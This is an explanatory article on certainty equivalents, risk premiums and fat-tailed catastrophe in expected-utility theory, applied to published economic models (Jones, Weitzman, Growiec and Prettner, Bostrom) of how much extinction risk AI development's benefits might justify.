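# Certainty equivalents and risk premiums in evaluating AI gambles with catastrophic tails

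## Certainty equivalents and risk premiums, and what a catastrophic tail does to them

A gamble is any choice whose possible outcomes have stated probabilities, and its certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person or society would value exactly as much. For example, if a coin toss pays $100 or nothing, someone who would trade it for a sure $40, but no less, has a certainty equivalent of $40. The risk premium is the average payoff minus the certainty equivalent. The toss pays $50 on average, so the risk premium is $10.

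Economists long used certainty equivalents and risk premiums mostly to study insurance and investment. Some now apply them to a much larger gamble, in which advanced AI might make people far richer and healthier but might also kill everyone. The best-known treatment is *The AI Dilemma* (2024), in which the economist Charles Jones asks how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for such gains. Published answers range from about one in 100,000 to over 90%. A gamble's catastrophic tail is the set of unlikely outcomes in which people lose nearly everything or everyone dies. To explain why the answers differ so much, this section starts with gambles over money and makes the tail steadily worse.

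### Expected utility and the shape of risk aversion

The calculation rests on expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put on an axiomatic footing in the 1940s. A utility function u attaches a number to each level of consumption, and the theory has people choose the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. If u flattens out as consumption rises, losing $10 hurts more than gaining $10 helps, and the person is risk averse. Write x for the uncertain payoff and E for the average over outcomes. Then:

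CE = u⁻¹(E[u(x)])

risk premium = E[x] − CE

In words: turn every payoff into utility, take the average, and find the sure payoff that has that much utility. Adding a constant to u, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes neither quantity. Only the curvature matters. (The constant will come back when death enters the gamble.)

The usual measures of curvature come from Pratt's *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (1964) and Arrow's *Aspects of the Theory of Risk Bearing* (1965). Absolute risk aversion, −u″(x)/u′(x), is the proportional rate at which the value of an extra dollar falls with each dollar added. Multiplying by x gives relative risk aversion, γ, which has no units and is roughly the percentage by which the value of extra consumption falls when consumption grows by 1%.

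Most of the work on AI gambles uses CRRA utility ("constant relative risk aversion"), the family in which γ is the same at every level of consumption:

u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ln c when γ = 1

An extra dollar is then worth c^(−γ). Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar if γ = 1 (log utility) and quarters it if γ = 2. At γ = 0 the person cares only about the average payoff.

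Pratt also supplied a shortcut. For a small risk with variance σ² around a mean of m, the premium is roughly

risk premium ≈ ½ × σ² × absolute risk aversion at m

Giving up a small sure amount π lowers utility by about π × u′(m). Bearing the risk lowers expected utility by about −½ × σ² × u″(m), from the second-order term of a Taylor series. Setting these two losses equal and solving for π gives π ≈ −½ × σ² × u″(m) / u′(m).

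A small gamble shows it working. Let the payoff be 110 or 90 with equal chance, and let γ = 2, so that u(x) = −1/x. The average of 1/110 and 1/90 is 1/99, so the certainty equivalent is 99 and the premium is 1. For the shortcut, the variance is 100 and absolute risk aversion at the mean is 2/100. Half of 100 times 0.02 is also 1. (An exact match is a quirk of γ = 2 with symmetrical two-way gambles. With log utility the true premium is 0.501 and the shortcut gives 0.5, which is still very good.)

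### A gamble with a catastrophic tail

Suppose a person can choose between a sure 100 and a gamble with a 99% chance of 1,000 and a 1% chance of 1. The gamble's mean is 990. With log utility, its certainty equivalent is 1,000^0.99 × 1^0.01, about 933, so the person should take the gamble. At γ = 2, the average of 1/x is 0.99/1,000 + 0.01/1 = 0.01099, and the certainty equivalent is 1/0.01099, about 91, so the person should take the sure 100. The switch from accepting the gamble to refusing it comes at a γ of about 1.98.

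The one-in-a-hundred outcome contributes 0.01 of that 0.01099, or 91%, and the prize contributes the rest. Making the prize bigger therefore helps little. Raising it from 1,000 to a million increases the certainty equivalent at γ = 2 from 91 to 99.99, and no prize of any size gets it to 100, because CRRA utility with γ above 1 has an upper bound. Log utility has no upper bound, and the same change in the prize raises the certainty equivalent from 933 to about 870,000.

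Pratt's shortcut misses all of this. At γ = 2 the true premium is about 899, and the shortcut puts it at about 10.

| Gamble | γ | Mean | Certainty equivalent | True premium | Pratt's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 or 90, equal chance | 2 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,089 or 891, equal chance | 2 | 990 | 980 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 (99%) or 1 (1%) | 1 | 990 | 933 | 57 | 5 |
| 1,000 (99%) or 1 (1%) | 2 | 990 | 91 | 899 | 10 |

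The second row shows how the formula can fail. A coin toss between 1,089 and 891 has practically the same mean and variance as the gamble with the catastrophic tail, so the formula gives both the same premium. That premium is right for the coin toss but too small by a factor of 90 for the other gamble, because variance does not distinguish frequent modest swings from a rare near-total loss.

A slightly more careful approximation would not fix this either. The formula uses only the slope and curvature of u at the mean and drops the rest of the Taylor series. For an outcome 989 below a mean of 990, each further term (at γ = 2) is only about 0.1% smaller than the one before, so hundreds of the dropped terms matter. With a catastrophic tail, one has to compute the certainty equivalent from its definition.

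Even the definition of a certainty equivalent breaks down if the bad outcome is zero consumption. For any γ of 1 or more, CRRA utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Any positive probability of that outcome makes the gamble's expected utility minus infinity, so its certainty equivalent is zero. This holds whether the chance of the bad outcome is one in a hundred or one in a trillion, and however large the prize is.

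With log utility, the certainty equivalent collapses abruptly when the worst outcome reaches zero. Reducing that outcome from 1 to one millionth lowers the certainty equivalent only from 933 to about 813, but reducing it to exactly zero makes the certainty equivalent zero. Values of γ below 1 avoid this collapse because utility at zero is then finite (at γ = 0.5 the certainty equivalent is 980), but 2 is a more common choice.

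### The dismal theorem

One might hope to escape by never assigning a probability to exactly zero consumption. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that this isn't enough.

Variance is enough to measure the effect of even large risks if the logarithm of consumption follows a normal distribution and utility is CRRA. Risk then lowers the growth rate of the certainty equivalent by exactly γσ²/2, where σ² is now the variance of growth. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) uses this rule to decide how long to wait for a reward that grows at random. Terrible outcomes are possible under a normal distribution, but their probabilities shrink so quickly that expected utility stays finite. However, the rule assumes that the decision-maker knows σ.

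Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) drops that assumption. In its model, consumption today is 1, and the decision-maker has to infer the spread of future log consumption from a finite number of past observations. Averaging over the possible values of the spread turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution. The two are almost identical in the middle, but the Student-t has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme loss shrinks more slowly than exponentially (here, only as a power of the loss in log consumption). The value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with the same loss, which more than offsets the falling probability. Expected marginal utility is therefore infinite, and so is the amount of consumption worth giving up today for one guaranteed unit in the future. This remains true with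 more data, as long as the amount of data is finite. Weitzman named the general result the "dismal theorem" and credited John Geweke with the first example of this kind, from 2001. The paper applies the result to climate change, but its list of other possible catastrophes includes "runaway computer systems."

To get usable numbers, Weitzman put a floor under consumption: a level D at which people die, with the utility of death set to zero. The floor depends on a parameter λ, the rate at which people trade consumption against the risk of death:

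D = [1 + (γ − 1)λ]^(−1/(γ−1))

For one person's life, λ might be around 100 times yearly consumption. For the survival of civilization it is presumably much larger, but nobody knows by how much. Strictly, the theorem is that expected marginal utility grows without limit as λ does.

In Weitzman's example, with γ = 2, λ = 1,000 and a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe, people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it. Rerunning the formula with λ = 100 gives 33%, and with λ = 10,000, 98%. The floor removes the infinity, but the answer depends heavily on where the floor is set.

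William Nordhaus, who built one of the standard economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under limited conditions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) describes two of them: utility must fall to minus infinity as consumption nears zero, and the probability of very low consumption must shrink slowly enough. To challenge the first condition, he imagined an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. With CRRA utility and γ above 1, people should pay even if the chance of impact were 10 to the power of minus one million. Since no society behaves like that, Nordhaus suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

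Nordhaus used data to challenge the second condition. He estimated how quickly larger collapses become rarer from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. In a simplified version of the model, with a tail about as fat as those estimates suggest, γ would have to be at least 4 for expected marginal utility to become infinite, which he considered higher than the values economists normally observe. This is a useful check on how fat ordinary economic tails are, but it covers only losses that countries have lived through, and Weitzman's argument was about losses outside that record.

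*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) criticizes utility functions in which marginal utility becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. Zero consumption usually means death, so marginal utility should get very large there but remain finite. Pindyck compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for global warming, both with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C, in a toy model where 10°C of warming destroys 91% of consumption. At γ = 2, expected marginal utility is 13 under the thin-tailed distribution and infinite under the fat-tailed one.

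Pindyck then capped marginal utility at the level it reaches at a chosen temperature. With the cap below nearly 10°C, the thin-tailed distribution gives the higher figure, and so the stronger case for paying to limit warming. With the cap at 20°C, his formula gives about 21 for the fat tail, well above the figure for the thin tail. Whether a fat tail strengthens the case for limiting warming therefore depends largely on how bad the worst outcomes are allowed to get.

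Weitzman had already conceded part of this when he answered Nordhaus's first critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that nobody would really pay 100% of output, and that modifying the utility function or truncating the probabilities easily removes the infinity. But he objected that the result then depends on the details of the modification, about which economists have little evidence. I don't think either reply answers this objection. If anything, Pindyck's numbers support it, since moving the cap is enough to reverse the ranking of the two distributions.

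A nonzero probability of extinction puts that much probability on zero consumption. If γ is 1 or more, expected utility is then minus infinity whatever the rest of the distribution looks like, so evidence that the tail is thin doesn't help. The only remaining remedy is to assign extinction a finite utility.

Choosing that utility is a substantive decision. For gambles over money, the constant in u made no difference. Once death has a utility of zero, the constant determines how much better it is to be alive at a given level of consumption than to be dead. The gamble between 1,000 and 1 already involved such a choice, if the 1 is read as the consumption level exactly as bad as extinction. If that level is 10 instead, the certainty equivalent at γ = 2 rises from 91 to about 503, and the person who refused the gamble now accepts it. If it is 0.1, the certainty equivalent falls to about 10. Jones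 sets the constant using evidence on how much people pay to reduce their own risk of dying.

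## Writing AI development as a gamble and finding the break-even risk

US government agencies value preventing one expected death at about $10 million, a figure economists call the value of a statistical life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the working paper that became *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones divides this sum by the 40 or so years that a typical 40-year-old has left, which gives about $250,000 per year of life. The average American consumes about $40,000 per year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

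Jones calls this ratio v(c) and ties it to the utility function as follows:

v(c) = [u(c) / u′(c)] / c

Dividing the utility of a year by u′(c) converts it into consumption, and dividing by c then expresses it in years of the person's own consumption. Jones wants v(c) to equal 6 at today's consumption, with the utility of death set to zero. Plain CRRA utility can't do this. At γ = 2 it is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption, so death would be better than any life at all. Jones therefore adds a constant, ū:

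u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1

If today's consumption is 1, then v(1) = 6 requires ū to be 6 for γ = 1, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

When γ is above 1, the term added to ū is negative and approaches zero as consumption grows, so utility rises towards a ceiling of ū. At γ = 2, a year of life has a utility of 6 today and can never have more than 7. Unlimited consumption would raise it by a sixth, while extinction would remove all of it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calibrates utility differently but has a ceiling for the same reason. Log utility has no ceiling but rises slowly. Consumption would have to grow 400-fold to double today's utility.

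The constant also fixes the consumption level at which life is no better than death. That level is about $100 a year for γ = 1, $5,700 for γ = 2 and $11,100 for γ = 3. Jones puts US living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries, where people therefore live on roughly $800 a year. At γ = 2 or 3, the formula implies that their lives are worse than death. This is not credible, so the calibration is best read as describing people about as rich as the average American, or richer.

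### Tenfold consumption or extinction

Suppose that AI either multiplies everyone's consumption by ten at once or, with probability p, kills everyone. Death has a utility of zero, so the gamble's expected utility is (1 − p) × u(10). Refusing it gives u(1), which is 6. The two are equal at the break-even risk:

p* = 1 − u(1)/u(10)

At γ = 2, u(10) is 7 − 1/10 = 6.9, and the break-even risk p* is 1 − 6/6.9, or about 13%. At a 5% risk, the gamble's expected utility is 0.95 × 6.9 = 6.555. The certainty equivalent is the sure consumption with that utility, and solving 7 − 1/c = 6.555 gives c ≈ 2.2.

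| γ | u(10) | Certainty equivalent, 5% risk | Certainty equivalent, 10% risk | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.30 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 28% |
| 2 | 6.90 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 13% |
| 3 | 6.495 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 7.6% |

The certainty equivalents are multiples of today's consumption. At γ = 3, a 10% risk of extinction makes the gamble as bad as a certain 13% cut in consumption. If extinction counts as zero consumption, average consumption under the gamble with a 5% risk is 9.5 times today's, so the risk premium is about 2.9 at γ = 1 and 8.3 at γ = 3.

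The risk premium stops being informative when the prize is large enough. If consumption becomes infinite instead of rising tenfold, with γ still at 2 and an extinction risk of 1%, expected utility is 0.99 × 7 = 6.93, the same as from a certain 14-fold rise. The average payoff is infinite, so the risk premium is infinite too, whether the extinction risk is 1%, one in a billion or 50%. The certainty equivalent and the break-even risk remain finite and can still be used to tell good gambles from bad ones. The break-even risk here is 14.3%, barely more than for the tenfold rise.

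### Risk that accrues each year

Jones's simpler model has a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone by adding up their welfare. The planner decides how many years, T, to run an AI that raises consumption by g = 10% a year and carries a yearly extinction risk of δ. Growth and risk both stop when the planner turns the AI off. As a simplification, all T years of growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors consume the same amount forever after. Expected welfare is then proportional to

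e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT))

The size of the population and the discount rate only multiply this expression, so neither affects the best choice of T.

Running the AI slightly longer costs δ × u(c) in expected utility and gains g × c × u′(c). The planner should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

v(c) = g/δ

With a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption, up from six. With log utility, this value is v(c) = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold. With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

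| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption | Total extinction risk | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 1.09 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 1.05 |

The first row gives Jones's best-known result, that a planner with log utility accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction. The gamble looks much less attractive in the last column, which follows from the same formulas. Taking that chance for a 55-fold rise in consumption is worth only as much as a sure doubling, which ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver in 35 years.

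Jones's simple model has no ordinary growth, so growth ends permanently when the AI is turned off. Tom Houlden changes this assumption in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (2024). With 2% growth available after the AI is turned off, and risk arriving over time, the optimal time to run the AI when utility is close to logarithmic falls from 37 years to 15 in one of Houlden's cases. In another, the planner never turns the AI on.

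The 33% risk is also below the 40% break-even risk for a 55-fold rise. The planner stops at 33% because another year of growth isn't worth the added risk, even though taking the gamble as a whole is still better than refusing it.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never turns the AI on, whatever γ is. The cutoff is a yearly risk of 1.67%. With log utility, it is best to run the AI for 40 years at a 1% risk and for less than 7 years at 1.5%. This sensitivity is awkward because Jones describes the 1% and 2% figures as "completely made up."

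### A single, one-off risk

Jones's richer model avoids having to guess the yearly risk. The planner now either adopts AI permanently or never does, and adoption carries a single, immediate chance of extinction. (Jones writes δ for this probability as well, but it is a different quantity from the yearly risk, so call it p.) The break-even risk has the same form as before, with total welfare over time, U, in place of u:

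p* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

U adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date and discounts it. Per person alive today, for γ above 1, it comes to

U = ū/r − 1/[(γ − 1) × (r + (γ − 1)g)], where r = ρ − b + m

Here ρ is the planner's discount rate, b the birth rate and m the yearly death rate. Together they make up r, the effective discount rate. The first term, ū/r, is what welfare would be if everyone lived at the utility ceiling from the start. The second term is the welfare people lose by starting below the ceiling, and it shrinks as growth speeds up.

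Jones sets r at 2% (1% for ρ − b and 1% for deaths) and growth without AI at 2%. At γ = 2, U without AI is 350 − 25 = 325. Growth of 10% raises U to 350 − 8.3 = 341.7, so p* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%. Infinite consumption raises U to 350, so p* = 7.1%.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
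| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

At γ = 2 and 3, even infinite consumption now justifies less risk than the tenfold rise did in the static example. The reason is ordinary growth. For infinite consumption and unchanged mortality, the break-even risk splits into two factors, with g₀ as growth without AI:

p* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1) × v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1) × g₀/r)

The left-hand factor is the static break-even risk, 14.3% at γ = 2 and 7.7% at γ = 3. The right-hand factor accounts for ordinary growth, which divides that risk by two at γ = 2 and by three at γ = 3. Growth lowers the break-even risk because a society that refuses the AI gamble still gets richer every year and approaches the ceiling. AI would only get it there sooner, while extinction would destroy the richer future as well as the present.

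The gradual arrival of AI's benefits matters less. Without ordinary growth, the break-even risk for 10% growth at γ = 2 would be about 12%, close to the 13% for an immediate tenfold rise. Near log utility, the break-even risk for 10% growth is higher than in the static example (35% against 28%), because consumption keeps growing past ten times today's level and further increases still add a good deal of utility.

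The 93% in the table depends on setting γ to 1.01, which gives utility a ceiling of 106, compared with its current level of 6. At γ = 1 there is no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, which Jones finds "unappealing." The formula gives 57% at γ = 1.1 and 17% at γ = 1.5. With Jones's other inputs, the break-even risk exceeds 90% only if γ is below 1.02.

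### Why longer lives escape the ceiling

The ceiling limits the utility of each year of life, not the number of years. If AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy in the model doubles from 100 years to 200. The effective discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, so ū/r rises by a third. That increase justifies a risk of about 25%, since 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25.

Faster growth adds little to the break-even risk when γ is above 1. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, the break-even risk would be about 26% at γ = 2 and 25% at γ = 3. Raising growth to 10% as well brings these only to 29% and 26.5%. A summary of Jones's 2023 lecture at Princeton's Markus' Academy describes the planner as trading off "lives vs lives" instead of lives against consumption. Medical progress therefore accounts for nearly all of the case for taking a large risk, and the earlier single-digit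 figures are more relevant for a reader who doubts that AI will double lifespans.

### Discounting the future less

Giving more weight to the future has opposite effects in these two cases. If AI leaves mortality unchanged, less discounting lowers the break-even risk, because more of the planner's welfare total lies in a long future that extinction would destroy. The break-even risk approaches zero as r does. When Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, r falls to 0.55%, and the break-even risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2 and from 2.6% to 0.9% at γ = 3.

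If AI halves mortality, the same change raises the break-even risk to 91% at both values of γ. With AI, the effective discount rate is now 0.05%, so the future is worth about 2,000 years of life at constant utility. Without AI, the rate is 0.55% and the future is worth about 182 years.

The 91% figure is fragile because it depends on r being almost zero with AI. Setting ρ − b to 0% instead of −0.45% lowers it to just over 50%. It also depends on population growth, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. To check whether this matters, Jones considers a world where the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling lifespans there doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50%. Jones concludes that population growth isn't important to the result. The tolerated risk is still large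 without it, but well below 91%.

The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) also lets AI raise birth rates. With infinite consumption, the acceptable risk then rises linearly with population growth until it reaches 100%. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare will therefore accept almost any risk in exchange for enough additional people.

### Lower figures since 2023, and what the models leave out

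Jones has since given lower numbers for the one-off gamble. In *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, the acceptable risks for 10% growth are about one in three, 2% and 0.5% for γ = 1, 2 and 3. Halving mortality raises the γ = 3 figure to 25%. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), a set of slides from the following month, adds that the willingness to take large risks for longer lives remains even if the social discount rate falls to zero.

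The change probably comes from Jones now discounting later generations less. Houlden describes a version of the model with two discount rates, one that people apply to their own future and one that the planner applies to future generations. In the 2023 formula, cutting r from 2% to 0.5% has a similar effect on the figures for 10% growth, giving about 2.2% at γ = 2 and 0.7% at γ = 3. Two rates would also explain why the figure for longer lives stays near 25% instead of rising to 91%. People who discount their own later years at 1% value a doubled lifespan only a third more than a normal one, whatever rate the planner applies to future generations.

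The 10% growth rate was deliberately generous. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulate growth under continued automation, and it reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI follows the historical pattern. In their extreme case, where the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. Even if growth rose to 2.5% immediately, and assuming no gain in lifespan, the 2023 formula would give a break-even risk of 0.8% at γ = 2 and 0.4% at γ = 3.

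The break-even risk also depends on when the gains arrive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that "weak links," the essential tasks that machines still do badly, will delay the large gains from AI but may make the dangers arrive sooner. If 10% growth began 20 years after society took the risk, the break-even risk at γ = 2 would fall from 4.9% to about 2.3%.

Jones acknowledges that the models omit a lot. According to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, Jones regards the results as neither predictive nor prescriptive. The models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would dispute. They also leave out spending on safety, the subject of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025).

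The one-off model also leaves out the option of waiting. Its break-even risk comes from comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it. If a few years of safety work could reduce the risk from 4% to 1%, a planner with a break-even risk of 4.9% might do better to wait, even though adopting AI now would be better than never adopting it.

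## Choosing the inputs: risk aversion, the value of life and longer lives

For growth of 10% a year and unchanged lifespans, Jones's break-even risk falls from 35% to 1.9% as γ rises from 1.01 to 3. Economists estimate γ from behavior, including how many hours people work. If γ is high, extra money loses value quickly as income rises, so people should work much less after a raise. In *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (2006), Raj Chetty applied this reasoning to 33 studies of labor supply and found an average γ of about 1. For γ to exceed 2, higher wages would have to reduce hours more sharply than any of those studies found.

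*Relative Risk Aversion* (2022), a meta-analysis by Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, pools about 1,000 estimates from 92 studies. Large estimates are more likely to be published than small ones. After correcting for this, the meta-analysis puts γ at about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

That range is too wide to settle the AI question. At γ = 7, Jones's formula gives a break-even risk of only 0.3% for 10% growth. The top of the range looks wrong for this purpose, since at γ = 7 Jones's calibration implies that living on less than about $22,000 a year is worse than death. The bottom is also hard to use, because the break-even risk changes fastest near γ = 1, where the economic estimates cluster. CRRA utility also assumes that γ stays the same while consumption rises tenfold or more, which can't be tested with data on wages and share prices.

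### One number for risk and for time

In these models γ sets both how strongly people dislike gambles and how strongly they prefer smooth consumption over time to consumption that starts low and ends high. The usual measure of willingness to shift consumption over time is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ, which is the percentage by which people raise future consumption relative to present consumption when the reward for waiting rises by 1%. Adding up CRRA utility over time forces ψ to equal 1/γ, so it can't describe someone who strongly dislikes risk but is happy for consumption to rise steeply.

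Epstein–Zin preferences, which Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin set out in 1989, give each attitude its own number:

V_t = [(1 − β) × c_t^(1−1/ψ) + β × CE(V_t+1)^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ))

CE(V) = (E[V^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ))

Here V_t is welfare from date t onward and β is the weight on the future. The person first reduces the uncertain future to its certainty equivalent, using γ, and then combines that sure amount with present consumption, using ψ. If γ = 1/ψ, the choices are the same as with ordinary CRRA utility.

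Separating the two attitudes doesn't remove the problem of giving extinction a value of zero. If V = 0 and risk aversion toward total utility is 1 or more, any positive risk of extinction makes the certainty equivalent zero, so the planner refuses every such gamble. Risk aversion below 1 has a milder effect. In the tenfold gamble with CRRA utility at γ = 2, a planner who averages utility accepts a risk of up to 13%, but one who also has a risk aversion of 0.5 toward total utility accepts only up to 6.7%.

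### The value of life that a model implies

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner use ordinary CRRA utility and leave Epstein–Zin preferences for later work. They compare growth of 30% a year under AI with 1.75% without it, and discount the future at 3%. The break-even risk of immediate extinction is 45% at γ = 1, 0.28% at γ = 1.5 and 0.001%, or about one in 100,000, at γ = 2. One passage mistakenly gives the middle figure as 0.0028%. Jones's figures also fall as γ rises, but much less steeply.

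The difference comes mainly from where each model sets utility to zero. Growiec and Prettner use

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or u(C) = ln C when γ = 1

where C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence, the level below which people die. Utility is zero at subsistence, as it is for the dead. That sounds reasonable, but it makes the value of a year of life depend on how far above subsistence people live today:

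v(C) = (C^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ − 1), or v(C) = ln C when γ = 1

The published results for all three values of γ fit a present consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would then be 85 cents a year. (One possible explanation is that the model takes consumption in dollars without dividing it by subsistence, since 47,000 is not far from what an average American consumes.)

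| γ | Published break-even risk | Implied v(c) | Implied value of a statistical life | Break-even risk if v(c) = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | $17 million | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | $690 million | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | $75 billion | 7.8% |

The implied value of a statistical life is v(c) times $40,000 of yearly consumption times 40 remaining years. At γ = 1 it is within a factor of two of the $10 million that US agencies use, but at γ = 2 it is 7,500 times too high. The last column shows the results when present consumption is rescaled so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's work. At γ = 2 this rescaling raises the tolerable risk about 6,800-fold.

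The effect is so large because utility has a ceiling. At γ = 2, utility is 1 − 1/C, which can never exceed 1. At 47,000 times subsistence, utility is already within about 0.002% of the ceiling, so even unlimited wealth would add almost nothing. At seven times subsistence, where v(c) equals 6, utility is one-seventh below the ceiling.

The same input affects the results on delayed extinction. At γ = 1.5, the planner accepts an AI that is certain to kill everyone only if extinction is at least 196 years away. With v(c) = 6, the threshold falls to 63 years.

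Growiec and Prettner also write that a more patient society would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their results support this at γ = 1, where cutting the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the break-even risk from 45% to 88%. At γ = 2, however, the same cut lowers it from about 1.2 to 0.2 in 100,000.

One could defend a very high value of life by arguing that the end of humanity is worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Weitzman similarly suggested a larger λ for civilization than for one person. But such a judgment should be an explicit assumption, and it shouldn't vary by a factor of thousands with γ.

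A reader should therefore compute v(c) at today's consumption before relying on any published break-even risk. Ordinary disagreement about the value of life matters much less than the gap in the table. For a tenfold rise in consumption at γ = 2, halving v(c) from 6 to 3 raises the break-even risk from 13% to 23%, and doubling it to 12 lowers the risk to 7%.

### Risk aversion over years of life

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) starts from years of life instead of consumption, and considers only people who are alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. At about 0.07% a year, this gives a life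 expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any extinction risk p below 97.1%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Jones's formula gives the same answer. It calculates the risk that longer lives alone justify as 1 minus the ratio of the two effective discount rates. With no discounting, no births and Bostrom's death rates, that is 1 − (1/1,400)/(1/40), or 97.1%.

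The calculation so far treats a 1,400-year life as 35 times as good as a 40-year one. Bostrom doubts that most people value life this way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He therefore applies CRRA utility to years of life, which makes the value of x years proportional to x^(1−γ).

Estimates from health economics typically put the power, 1 − γ, between 0.65 and 0.85. His main choice is 0.74, so γ is 0.26. Without discounting, the break-even risk is then 1 − (40/1,400)^0.74, or about 93%. Varying the power from 0.65 to 0.85 only moves the break-even risk from 90% to 95%.

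A γ for consumption can't be used as a γ for years of life. With this utility function, a γ of 1 or more over years would make immediate death infinitely bad, so no benefit could justify even a small risk of it, such as the risk from crossing a road.

The certainty equivalent shows how much risk a γ of 0.26 allows. For a coin flip between 1,400 years and immediate death, it is

(0.5 × 1,400^0.74)^(1/0.74) ≈ 549 years

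The average is 700 years, so the risk premium is only 151 years. Someone with 40 years left and this γ would refuse a coin flip between death and 80 more years but accept one between death and 103 more. Many people would surely refuse that too. The health estimates also come from questions about ordinary lifespans, so applying them to 1,400 years extrapolates very far.

Discounting matters more than γ here. If people discount future years at 3%, the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44% under risk neutrality, and from 93% to 35% at γ = 0.26.

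### Waiting for AI to become safer

If safety work can reduce the risk, the best launch date depends on how fast it does so. Let p₀ be the extinction risk of launching today and s the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be today's yearly death rate (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). With no discounting and no risk aversion, Bostrom's formula for the best launch date is

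t* = (1/s) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)]

A negative result means it is best to launch at once. The formula amounts to launching once the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s). Above that level, waiting a little longer saves more expected years of life through added safety than are lost to deaths before the launch.

Suppose launching today carries a 50% risk and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, so s is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. The best wait is then 9.4 years, which lowers the risk to 19%. About a fifth of the people alive today die in the meantime, but average remaining life expectancy is about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

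| Yearly cut in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk is now 20% | Wait if risk is now 50% | Wait if risk is now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waiting times come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the launch thresholds follow from the formula. Waiting often isn't worthwhile if progress is very slow, and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast.

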